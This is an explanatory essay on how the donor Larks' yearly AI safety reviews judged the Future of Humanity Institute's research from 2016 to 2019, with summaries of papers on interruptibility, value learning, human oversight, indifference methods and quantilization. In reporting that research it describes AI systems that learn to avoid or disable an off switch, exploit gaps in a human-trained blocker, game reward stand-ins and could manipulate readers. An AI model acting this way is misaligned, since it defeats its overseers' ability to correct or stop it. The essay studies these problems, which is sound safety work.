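# How Larks' annual AI safety reviews judged the Future of Humanity Institute's non-governance research, 2016 to 2021

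## The reviews, their method and the institute they judged

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Its researchers worked mainly on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* listed macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety as the institute's four core areas. Macrostrategy was FHI's name for research on how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. It included ethics, forecasts of future technology and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in so large a universe). Technical AI safety is mathematical or machine-learning work on making AI systems do what people intend. At FHI it included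 value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or statements, and corrigibility, the design of systems that let people correct them or switch them off. At the end of 2016 the institute had about 24 people, including research associates and support staff, a third more than a year earlier.

Every December from 2016 to 2021, a donor with a background in finance, writing under the pseudonym Larks, published a review of organisations working on AI safety. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Larks wrote for people who had already decided to give money to reduce the risk from AI but did not know where to send it. Some evaluators had looked at single organisations, but Larks had found nobody who compared them. Larks offered to do something similar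 to GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by the good they do per dollar. Larks also compared the role to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies so that investors can choose among them. At the start of 2018 the EA Newsletter described the first review as the most upvoted post in the Forum's history.

### How Larks reached a verdict

Larks looked at what each organisation had produced in a year and what it had spent. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of average cost-effectiveness. A donor cares more about how much good the next dollar would do, so the reviews also considered room for more funding, which is how much useful work an extra donation would make possible given the money an organisation already has. A superb institute with plenty of money may be a worse place to give than a decent one that is about to run out, and much of what Larks wrote about FHI depends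 on this difference between average cost-effectiveness and the value of an extra donation.

Larks acknowledged from the start, in 2016, that the comparison with GiveWell has a limit. GiveWell can estimate years of life saved and investors can count profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper has reduced the risk of human extinction. Larks relied on judgement instead, and in both 2017 and 2018 admitted to having once again failed to turn the choice of charity into a science.

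Larks based each review on reading a large number of the year's papers, counting the year from December to November because the review came out before December's work did. Larks judged each paper by how much it added to the understanding of the strategic situation, or how far it advanced a problem that a powerful AI system would face, such as how to act when unsure what is morally right. Technical papers generally ranked highest, because their results build on one another and they can impress mainstream machine-learning researchers, whose agreement Larks thought was necessary for useful policy. Larks gave strategy papers less weight, particularly from 2018.

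Larks also asked about replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else would have produced the same work anyway. Companies that build self-driving cars will solve some safety problems for their own reasons, so a donor who funds the same work adds little. Abstract work on how a superintelligent system might behave is much less replaceable, since few people would take it up unless they were worried about existential risk. However, it depends on theoretical arguments that nobody can yet check against a real case, whereas researchers who try to make present-day systems safer can run an experiment and find out that they were wrong. In 2018 Larks wrote about being unsure how to weigh the two approaches against each other.

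When a paper had authors from several organisations, Larks assumed in 2016 that the first author had done most of the work, and if an author belonged to both a university and an existential-risk group, Larks credited the group. Stuart Armstrong had ties to both FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mostly pure mathematics, and Larks counted him under FHI. An institute that collaborated as widely as FHI could receive less credit under these rules, and Larks conceded that anyone who thinks outside co-authors help the field to grow might object to them.

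Larks put the donation decision at the end, encoded in rot13, so that readers would form their own view of the evidence first. Rot13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, and applying it a second time restores the original text.

### Reserves as a measure of urgency

From 2018 Larks tried to estimate each organisation's reserves, or runway: the time it could operate on the money it held or that funders had promised. The formula in the 2018 review was

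reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

and from 2019 it was

reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget).

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a machine-learning safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how the second one works. At the end of 2019 CHAI had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $2.15 million in 2020, so its reserves would last about 2.2 years. MIRI had $9.35 million and a budget of $6.8 million, enough for 1.4 years, so it needed money sooner. Larks nonetheless planned to donate to CHAI that year and not to MIRI, because CHAI's output was good, small donors had few other ways to fund technical safety research, and MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work. Larger reserves therefore weakened the case for a donation but did not rule it out.

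Results from the two formulas are not comparable. If a funder had committed $1 million a year to CHAI, the 2018 formula would have divided $4.65 million by $1.15 million, giving about four years instead of 2.2. That formula could also count the same pledge twice, as a grant in the numerator and as committed funding in the denominator, unless the person calculating kept the two separate. Larks chose a cruder calculation than some organisations proposed, in order to treat them all alike, and warned that the figures were only suggestive. The organisations also had to supply the figures themselves, and FHI provided none in 2021, when Larks understood that Oxford had banned it from fundraising.

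Larks counted large reserves against a charity because that charity or another could be spending the money on research now, and next year's donors can pay for next year's work. Larks also worried that an organisation with several years of money in hand does not have to convince anyone that its work is worth paying for, and may drift or, in Larks' phrase, go "rogue". Larks accepted, however, that a charity wants protection against the whims of donors, especially if it would be expensive to close and start again.

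In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves should be enough. A commenter pointed out that a charity that raises money once a year and holds only twelve months' reserves comes close to bankruptcy every year, while eighteen months' reserves would give it half a year to recover from a bad fundraising drive. Larks first replied that a charity with twelve months' reserves in December would survive until the following December, when donors could rescue it, but then granted that this was unfair to those donors and that eighteen months might be the better threshold. The 2019 review used eighteen months.

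Larks' second argument from 2018 is harder to accept. Suppose a charity wants larger reserves than its donors think reasonable. It cuts its activities to make the money last, the donors conclude that a smaller charity needs smaller reserves, and the charity cuts again. If this continues, its budget falls to zero and the money goes to groups that turn donations into research faster. Larks considered this a benefit, but it is one only if financially cautious charities also tend to do slow or poor research, and Larks gave no evidence that they do. An employer that hires researchers for several years at a time may have good reason to hold cash.

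### What an outside reader could judge

Larks granted that judging organisations by past output favours older ones, since a new group's value lies in work it has not yet done. FHI, eleven years old at the first review and large for the field, stood to benefit. Larks defended the bias by comparing new organisations to start-ups. People who know the founders fund a start-up first, and the company can sell shares to the public once it has a record that strangers can check. Larks argued that donors without inside knowledge should likewise leave new organisations to donors who have it.

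Larks went further and argued that even insiders should give more weight to past results. Larks described many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area as looking for someone very clever who understood the problem and backing that person. Larks saw merit in this approach but feared that it sent too much money to good talkers and to the funders' own friends. A reader with access only to published work can at least give reasons that other people can check. But that reader misses whatever researchers share only in private documents, as Larks admitted in 2019.

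The method also undervalues work that doesn't produce papers. Larks gave little credit for workshops and outreach, reasoning that an outsider cannot tell what they achieved and that a good workshop should lead to papers anyway. This left out a good deal of the Future of Humanity Institute's work. FHI reported holding weekly meetings in 2016 with researchers from the AI company DeepMind, and a 22-day series of talks in Berkeley, run with MIRI, that drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions. Its staff also drew up a list of funding ideas for improving the long-term future, presented it to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency, and reported that some of the ideas had already been taken up. This was a practical use of macrostrategy, but a count of publications would barely reflect it. The reviews' focus on AI also put macrostrategy and biotechnology at a disadvantage.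 Larks covered FHI's research on other risks only briefly and left some of it unread.

Larks worked alone, had a full-time job elsewhere, and had to assess probability theory, machine-learning experiments and moral philosophy within a few weeks or months of each other. In 2019 Larks wrote that non-experts find wordy papers much easier to evaluate than technical ones, even though the technical ones matter more. Larks also disclosed in 2018 and 2019 that the reviews generally did not involve checking proofs and relied on researchers to report their simulations honestly. So when Larks called a technical FHI paper excellent, the praise was for its question and apparent result, and did not mean that Larks had confirmed the mathematics.

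### Preferences and ties

From 2018, Larks stated a mild preference for funding groups outside the Bay Area, which could only help an institute in Oxford. Larks thought the Bay Area was very expensive and badly run, disliked having so much of the field in one place, and suspected that funders favoured groups near them.

A commenter on the 2021 review replied that Larks should compare results instead of making general complaints about the Bay Area. The commenter suggested comparing organisations in the same field, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, or the long-term research at Open Philanthropy (the largest funder of AI safety research in these years, since renamed Coefficient Giving) with that of FHI and its neighbours in Oxford and Cambridge. The commenter thought enough people had worked in both places to make the comparison meaningful, and added that the Bay Area had by far the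 world's best record for producing technology companies. Larks doubted that such a small, messy sample would settle much, and said location hardly mattered once one had read an organisation's papers. Larks had not checked, but believed that most of their past donations had gone to Bay Area groups. If so, the preference against the Bay Area had little effect in practice, and it probably had almost no influence on Larks' verdicts on FHI.

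Larks' personal ties are harder to discount. In each of the first three reviews, Larks disclosed having once applied for a job at FHI, and in 2017 and 2018 also disclosed having friends who worked there. Larks had also been a summer fellow at MIRI, the group the reviews most often compared with FHI. Gregory Lewis, an FHI researcher, read drafts of the 2018 and 2019 reviews, and was the lead author of a biotechnology paper covered in the 2018 review. None of this shows that Larks was too kind to FHI, and readers who knew about the ties could allow for them.

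In 2021 Larks reported having acquired many conflicts of interest, could not disclose some of them because of another ethical obligation, and told readers to assume a conflict with any organisation in the review. This was awkward because in 2016 Larks had criticised Open Philanthropy for its staff's close personal ties to people at MIRI, which it was then evaluating. Larks acknowledged having been demanding of others about conflicts of interest.

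### Governance research in the FHI verdicts

Until 2021 Larks judged FHI as a whole, including its large programme on AI governance, the study of how states, companies and other institutions should handle AI. In the 2018 review, for example, Larks discussed a research agenda for AI governance by FHI's Allan Dafoe between a technical paper on question-answering systems and a survey of natural extinction risks. Dafoe's group got its own section only after it left FHI in 2021 to become a separate organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Larks remarked in that section that the group's work at FHI had been quite good, so governance research probably contributed to the earlier praise of the institute, though there is no way to tell how much. Governance can be separated from other research in Larks' comments on single papers, but not in the overall verdicts on FHI before 2021 or the decisions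 about whether to give it money.

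## 2016 and 2017: a recommendation to donate, then FHI's withdrawal from review

In 2016 Larks found FHI's research more varied than MIRI's. Larks gave most attention to two pieces of technical safety research, one on AI systems that people can interrupt and one on value learning.

### Safe interruptibility

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI asked what happens if people repeatedly interrupt such a system while it is learning. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, which gives the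 robot a reason to stay indoors even though its designers want the boxes brought in. For the same reason, a more capable system might learn to disable its off switch.

The remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change that people force on the robot's behaviour, and not as part of the task it learns. An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

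Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning scores an action by the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available next. An interruption changes what the robot does next, but the best available action is still the same, so the score doesn't change. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced it, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by making Sarsa use an action the robot would have chosen itself. Their proofs require the robot to keep trying every action, so the off switch has to fail some of the time early in training and becomes fully reliable only in the limit.

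Larks had thought that Armstrong was trying to make AI systems indifferent to an off switch through the design of their goals or prior beliefs. This paper and a second one by Armstrong seemed to cover only interruptions during training, and would not stop an AI system from predicting an interruption and trying to prevent it. Larks became less sure of understanding the research programme, but trusted that it made sense because the papers seemed to belong together.

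Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made much the same criticism in *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry from February 2017. The method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about an AI system that foresees one before anybody has switched it off. Orseau and Armstrong claimed more than this, with a proof that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. They offered the proof as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown. But the proof treats interruptions as part of the agent, not as part of the world the agent learns about. A system clever enough to work out that it has an off switch might count them as part of that world, so Larks had good reason for the doubt.

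Larks was at least as impressed by the collaboration with DeepMind as by the result, and called work with leading AI researchers "incredibly valuable". The Future of Humanity Institute reported that more than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper and that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg pinned tweets about it.

### Learning what people want from what they do

Most methods of value learning assume that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. Such a method would conclude that a daily smoker who wishes to quit simply likes smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to allow for false beliefs and for temptation. They modelled temptation by multiplying the value of a reward that is d steps away by

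1 / (1 + kd)

where a larger k means a more impatient person. Someone like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, and yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

In the main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the cafe. Given an observed path, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error. It can therefore infer that Alice prefers the cafe even though she ate donuts.

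Evans and his co-authors also gave the program three trips by one person, who chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program calculated a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, whereas a program that ignored temptation inferred a preference for donuts. When fifty people saw the same trips, 54% said the cafe. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split and gives the program little support. Two other experiments support the program better, because people in them readily explained single trips by temptation or by ignorance of which shops were open.

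Larks thought this paper and a related one from 2015 were some of the best work on the subject, but objected that they had too many free parameters. The papers show which combinations of preference and bias could have produced a person's behaviour, but not how to tell which is the true one. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences. Their program does rank the possible explanations, but the ranking depends partly on its starting assumptions. The 59% figure, for example, rises if one assumes that people rarely act at random. More data of the same kind would not remove the difficulty, and FHI researchers later proved that preferences cannot be deduced from behaviour alone.

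Larks also mentioned Jan Leike, who had moved from FHI to DeepMind but remained an FHI research associate. Leike had proposed a measure of how thoroughly an AI system has explored the parts of its environment that matter to its goals. Larks thought the problem was still far from solved. Larks was optimistic about Leike's future work but pessimistic about being able to judge it.

### Openness and risk policy

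Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* compared the costs and benefits of sharing AI research with those of keeping it secret. Larks found it as comprehensive as one would expect from Bostrom. Much of it seemed obvious once read, but Larks thought that collecting enough trivial points could produce something valuable. Larks also thought that only someone concerned about AI safety would have written it. Larks feared that people who wanted to set up open AI groups would ignore the paper, and suggested that publishing it in a journal might give it more prestige. According to FHI's review of the year, the journal *Global Policy* had accepted it for publication in 2017.

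Larks was less enthusiastic about three collaborations with the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford group that advised governments. One paper argued that society spends too little on protecting people from rare, large catastrophes compared with smaller, more frequent ones. Another proposed using liability insurance to make laboratories bear the cost of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Larks considered the economics solid and liked a point about firms competing with irrational rivals, but complained that the first paper ignored the danger of an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. Larks expected this approach to make little difference to AI risk, though it might help with biosecurity. The third was a general report on catastrophic risks, which Larks admitted not having read.

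These papers were somewhat relevant to where to donate. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared offices with FHI, had absorbed the Global Priorities Project, and Larks saw no way for donors to ensure that extra money reached the project. Larks thought that if the project's supporters gave to FHI instead, the project's researchers might end up working at FHI.

### FHI or MIRI

Larks named five papers or projects as the most valuable of 2016. Two came from MIRI, and a third came partly from MIRI, with Leike as lead author. Larks credited only the interruptibility work to FHI, jointly with DeepMind. The fifth, a survey of practical safety problems by researchers at Google and elsewhere, had no real link to MIRI or FHI.

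On this count MIRI did better, but Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly. MIRI was looking for the mathematical foundations of reasoning and decision-making, and much of that might be irrelevant if researchers could build general AI just by adding layers to a neural network. But Larks believed that nobody else would do MIRI's research if it stopped, whereas FHI was only "pretty irreplaceable". And if MIRI was right about how AI would develop, its work was more vital than FHI's.

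FHI spent £1.1 million in 2016, which Larks converted to about $1.38 million, and MIRI spent about $1.75 million. FHI's budget also paid for work on biotechnology and macrostrategy, while MIRI worked only on AI, so the comparison is a little unfair to FHI. Larks had no breakdown of how much FHI spent on AI research alone.

Larks was somewhat reassured about how FHI would use more money. People other than the founders had produced the year's best work at both institutes, which suggested to Larks that both institutes had already got through the difficult stage when a small group loses the advantages of being small. Larks also knew FHI well and had never heard of financial mismanagement there, and took this as modest evidence that there had been none.

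In a passage encoded in rot13, Larks decided to give to both MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI, and to make a smaller donation to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studied several existential risks on a budget of about $170,000 a year. Larks did not say how much more MIRI would get. The split between MIRI and FHI fits the reasoning fairly well, since Larks had a strong argument for each and no way to weigh one against the other.

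In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted FHI £1,620,452, or about $2 million (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). That was nearly one and a half times what FHI had spent in all of 2016. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves and to hire more staff (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In an update that spring, FHI described its financial position as healthy, said it still accepted donations, and expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017. At that rate, the addition to reserves alone would last about nine months. Larks could not have known about the grant in December 2016, but it made an extra donation to FHI less valuable.

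### FHI asks to be left out

In 2017 FHI asked Larks not to include it in the review. Larks was disappointed and gave no opinion on whether to donate to FHI, but said it would otherwise have been a strong candidate, depending on its funding situation. Larks called FHI's list of publications impressive and noted how many were collaborations.

Larks gave no reason for the request, and FHI does not seem to have published one. The Open Philanthropy grant may have made small donations less important, but FHI was still accepting them in the spring. It was also still growing, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update July 2017* (2017) reported that it had secured 50% more office space. Larks also reviewed the work of CHAI, the Berkeley group, briefly, but explained that CHAI was not looking for more money that year.

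Some of FHI's research still appeared elsewhere in the review. Larks discussed a paper on human oversight of reinforcement learning under AI Impacts, a small group that studies when AI might reach human level, because a member of the group was the second author. FHI had reported that its own researcher Owain Evans led the work. Larks also briefly praised two FHI papers.

### *Trial without Error*

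The first, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), builds on that oversight paper. It examines whether an AI system can learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic mistake. A person watches the system, blocks any catastrophic action, substitutes a safe one and gives the system a penalty. A second program, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over.

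They tried this on three Atari games, with about four and a half hours of human oversight in each. They counted three events as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, the systems caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Oversight eliminated them in Pong and Space Invaders and cut the death rate in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

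Penalties without blocking did not work as well. In Pong, a system that had mastered the game would gradually forget how bad a catastrophe was and try one again. The Blocker could fail too. In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level and score more points. After 16 million frames, the system found a way to do this that an early version of the Blocker did not recognise. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting mistakes in the training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of twenty.

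Saunders and colleagues then estimated how much human time the method needs:

human time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed for training)

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. The Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, so training it took a little over four hours. A system that has already learned to avoid catastrophes attempts one only about once in 100,000 observations, so the same training would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year.

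Larks called the idea cute, and was most impressed that the researchers had concluded their approach would not scale, since researchers seldom publish negative results. Donors have good reason to value such results, which save other people from spending money on the same method. Larks slightly overstated the finding by paraphrasing "would not scale" as "would not work". The estimates apply to this version of the method, and the paper lists ways to reduce the labour, such as calling the person back only when the system meets unfamiliar situations. Researchers have continued to automate more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot-training agent that learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a human able to take over as a last resort.

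### Sleeping aliens

Larks' other choice was a work of macrostrategy on the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced civilisations may exist but be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. By a law of physics known as Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least

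E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The universe is cooling, so the same energy will pay for more computation later. A civilisation that waited more than a trillion years might get 10<sup>30</sup> times as much, and would be hard to see in the meantime. The hypothesis also requires that such civilisations arose long before humanity, spread widely, solved their problems of coordination and can defend their territory.

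Larks inferred that the Fermi paradox is not evidence against AI as an existential risk, but did not spell out the argument. Presumably, the reasoning is that if civilisations often built AI systems that destroyed them and then spread through space, people should be able to see the results, so the empty sky suggests that this does not happen. But the sky would also look empty if the AI systems were dormant.

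The physics has not held up well. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, pointed out that a civilisation need not dump its waste heat into the cold background of space. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and can absorb the disorder that computation produces, at a rate that does not depend on the background temperature. Until a civilisation had taken over and used up all the matter it could reach, it would gain nothing by waiting and would have a reason to expand. Anders Sandberg confirmed to them that their summary of the original argument was fair. Robin Hanson had been an FHI research associate, and Jess Riedel had read drafts of Larks' first two reviews.

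The reply removes the main reason to expect sleeping aliens, and therefore this argument for Larks' conclusion. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. For instance, if intelligent life is extremely rare, few civilisations would ever have built a dangerous AI system, and an empty sky would be weak evidence about what happens to those that do.

### The 2017 donations

Larks gave significant donations to MIRI and GCRI that year and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. Larks found it a hard year for an outside donor, because some of the groups doing the best work already had plenty of money and MIRI's research had become harder to judge. GCRI stood out for how much it produced on about $117,000. Larks had agreed not to assess FHI, so the lack of a donation to it did not mean that Larks thought its work had become worse or that the other groups were better places to give.

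## 2018 and 2019: high marks for research, doubts about the need for money

FHI returned to the review in December 2018. Larks praised its research that year and the next, but donated to other groups both times. Larks gave the warmest praise to technical papers. One addressed how to tell what people want when they do not always act on it, a problem that Evans and his co-authors had left open in their work on temptation.

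### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Suppose a woman can choose tea or coffee every morning and always chooses tea. An AI system watching her could explain this in at least three ways.

| Explanation | Value of tea to her | Value of coffee to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whichever she values more |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whichever she values less |
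| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the values |

All three fit her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for another year would not show which is true. But a system meant to please her should bring tea if the first is true, coffee if the second is, and either if the third is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divided an explanation into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. An explanation fits if

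p(R) = π

where π is everything the person would do in every situation. For any π and any R, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore R and simply produce π. They assumed that the observer already knows π completely, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of data. An AI system that picks one of the fitting reward functions and acts on it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

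The usual way to break such a tie is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π. The fixed rule contains π and almost nothing else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The rational and anti-rational explanations differ by only a couple of minus signs, so they are about equally long, and simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

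A sensible account of a real person would probably be longer than any of these, because it would have to describe the person's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, for example, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to include the size of that effect and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann had no proof that the sensible account would be longer, and labelled the claim a conjecture. Their other results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They concluded that designers must build in some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. People seem to share such assumptions already, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

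Larks thought the basic point was quite trivial but admitted not having realised how big a problem it was for value learning. The result about simplicity seemed more significant, and Larks called the paper excellent. Larks was less sure about one of the proposed remedies, assuming that people's statements about their own values are generally true. Speaking is also behaviour, so the same problem seems to recur. Larks suggested looking to psychology or evolutionary biology instead.

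### The reply from Berkeley

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues at CHAI tried to learn people's biases and preferences together. They accepted the impossibility proof and added assumptions to get around it. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the system is already given the person's preferences for some of the tasks.

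They simulated people who moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks, and half also acted partly at random. A neural network learned to imitate how they planned, and the system used it to work out what they wanted. Planning with the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5% of the possible reward when the system was given some of the rewards beforehand, and 86.4% when it relied only on the assumption that people were nearly rational. Treating everyone as perfectly rational earned 67.0%, and allowing for random slips earned 79.7%.

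However, a neural network plans only approximately. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the learned planners stayed below 90%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. Their figures support that conclusion mainly for people who never act at random. Across all the simulated people, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it made no allowance for random actions and did very badly with some of the people who took them.

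When they removed the assumption that people are nearly rational, the system earned 2.6% of the possible reward. This was their most important result for the dispute with Armstrong and Mindermann, because it means the learning had worked thanks to an assumption that nobody could have obtained from the behaviour, as the proof predicts.

Larks called this paper excellent too, and took it to show that something impossible in theory is possible in practice. That is a little generous, since Shah and colleagues described their findings as mixed and did not test real people. Larks also doubted that there are any tasks where we can safely assume we know what people want, because people are often most irrational about the most important things, such as love. The same doubt applies to the assumption that people are nearly rational.

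Armstrong's own next step was a 2019 research agenda for modelling how human minds represent the world and extracting partial preferences from those representations, instead of from behaviour alone. Larks found the agenda very interesting and recommended reading it with a published response.

### Indifference

In 2018 Larks also gave top marks to *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). The paper continued the programme behind the off-switch work, which Larks had struggled to follow two years earlier. It collected ways to stop an AI system from manipulating an event that its reward depends on. Related methods make a system act as though some event could never happen, or let people change its goal without the system trying to prevent or cause the change.

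Their example is a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving anyone with a wristband. Humans check only one guest in a hundred, so the robot gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. One solution is to base the bar reward on whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. Nothing the robot does at the door can change that, so it goes back to judging age as well as it can.

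Larks found the example slightly confusing, because a much larger fine for wrong wristbands would also work, as in the economics of crime. But the designer would have to know the chance of a check in advance to set the fine.

In a second paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke applied indifference to an AI system that only answers questions. The system earns a reward only when a machine checks its answer and deletes it before anyone reads it, so the system gains nothing by writing answers that manipulate people. Larks thought this was clever and was glad to see the theory put to use. But the method works only for questions whose answers a machine can check, and it assumes the system cannot manipulate the checker, which Larks called a big assumption.

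### A cooler reception for strategy

Larks was less impressed by Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It discusses the possibility that civilisation will destroy itself by default once it reaches a certain level of technology, for example because individuals can easily make weapons of mass destruction. Larks read it as essentially an argument for a global police state or something similar. Larks enjoyed the historical detail, such as how little influence Manhattan Project scientists had on the later use of nuclear weapons, but thought the paper added little by Bostrom's standards. It only briefly addressed the questions Larks considered new, including whether cryptography could allow surveillance without tyranny and whether global surveillance might itself be an existential risk. Larks also doubted that surveillance was neglected, given what governments are like.

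Larks was cooler partly because of a general change in how Larks judged strategy work. Larks had found strategy papers useful in earlier years, but in 2018 wrote that fewer of them were changing Larks' views, and gave them less weight. Larks now thought of progress in AI safety as a cycle in which researchers find interesting problems and solve them, and each step attracts more researchers. Strategy had no place in that cycle, except for technical questions such as which approach to safety is more promising. In 2019 Larks also suspected that people interested in AI would produce much of the strategy work anyway, which made it more replaceable.

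This was bad for FHI, because macrostrategy was one of its main areas. Still, Larks did not dismiss the subject. In 2018 Larks wrote favorably about Anders Sandberg's survey of natural extinction risks, which concluded that man-made risks are much larger. The following year Larks discussed a paper in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie and others, including FHI researchers, used the length of human history to conclude that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is very unlikely to exceed 1 in 14,000. Larks thought the main use of such a limit was to direct attention to man-made risks, for which history provides no comparable reassurance.

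### Quantilization

Designers often give an AI system a measurable stand-in for what they really want, and a system that pushes the stand-in as high as possible may do something useless. Quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits the damage by making the system optimise the stand-in less strongly. The system takes a set of actions that people trust, such as actions recorded from humans doing the task, and ranks them by the stand-in. It then picks at random from the best fraction q of them, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser, restricted to things people have done.

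The protection comes from a simple limit:

chance of an action ≤ (its chance in the trusted set) / q

If people do something disastrous once in a thousand attempts, a system with q = 0.1 will do it at most once in a hundred. If the trusted actions cause hidden harm of at most k on average, the system's actions cause at most k/q on average. A smaller q weakens this guarantee but improves the system's score on the stand-in.

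Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that such a guarantee requires a limit on how far the stand-in can understate an action's value. Without that limit, the trusted set might look harmless on average only because the large hidden benefits of some low-scoring actions offset the large hidden harms of high-scoring ones. Picking from the top-scoring actions would then cause the harms without the offsetting benefits.

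Ryan Carey, who worked at FHI, then tried the method on three computer tasks:

| Task | Stand-in | What the plain optimiser did | Quantilization compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
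| Play pinball without a known trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Quantilization beat the plain optimiser in all three tasks, but imitation, the simpler method, did better than quantilization in two of them. The exception was Pinball, which was also the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which is not true of imitation.

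Larks thought the paper was excellent and that the technique did a decent job, but worried about the comparison with imitation. Larks suggested that the optimisation algorithms were perhaps badly suited to the tasks, in which case beating them would prove little. A shortage of examples may also have affected the results. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so a system that learned from the top tenth would have had only 38. The experiments show how easily plain optimisation goes wrong, but they give weak support for choosing quantilization over imitation.

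### Growth, services and lava

The other FHI paper that Larks called excellent in 2019 was a work of strategy, even though Larks gave such work less weight. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* models a society that divides its spending between consumption and safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them, and they spend a larger share on safety. Humanity's survival depends on whether this spending reduces risk faster than growing consumption increases it.

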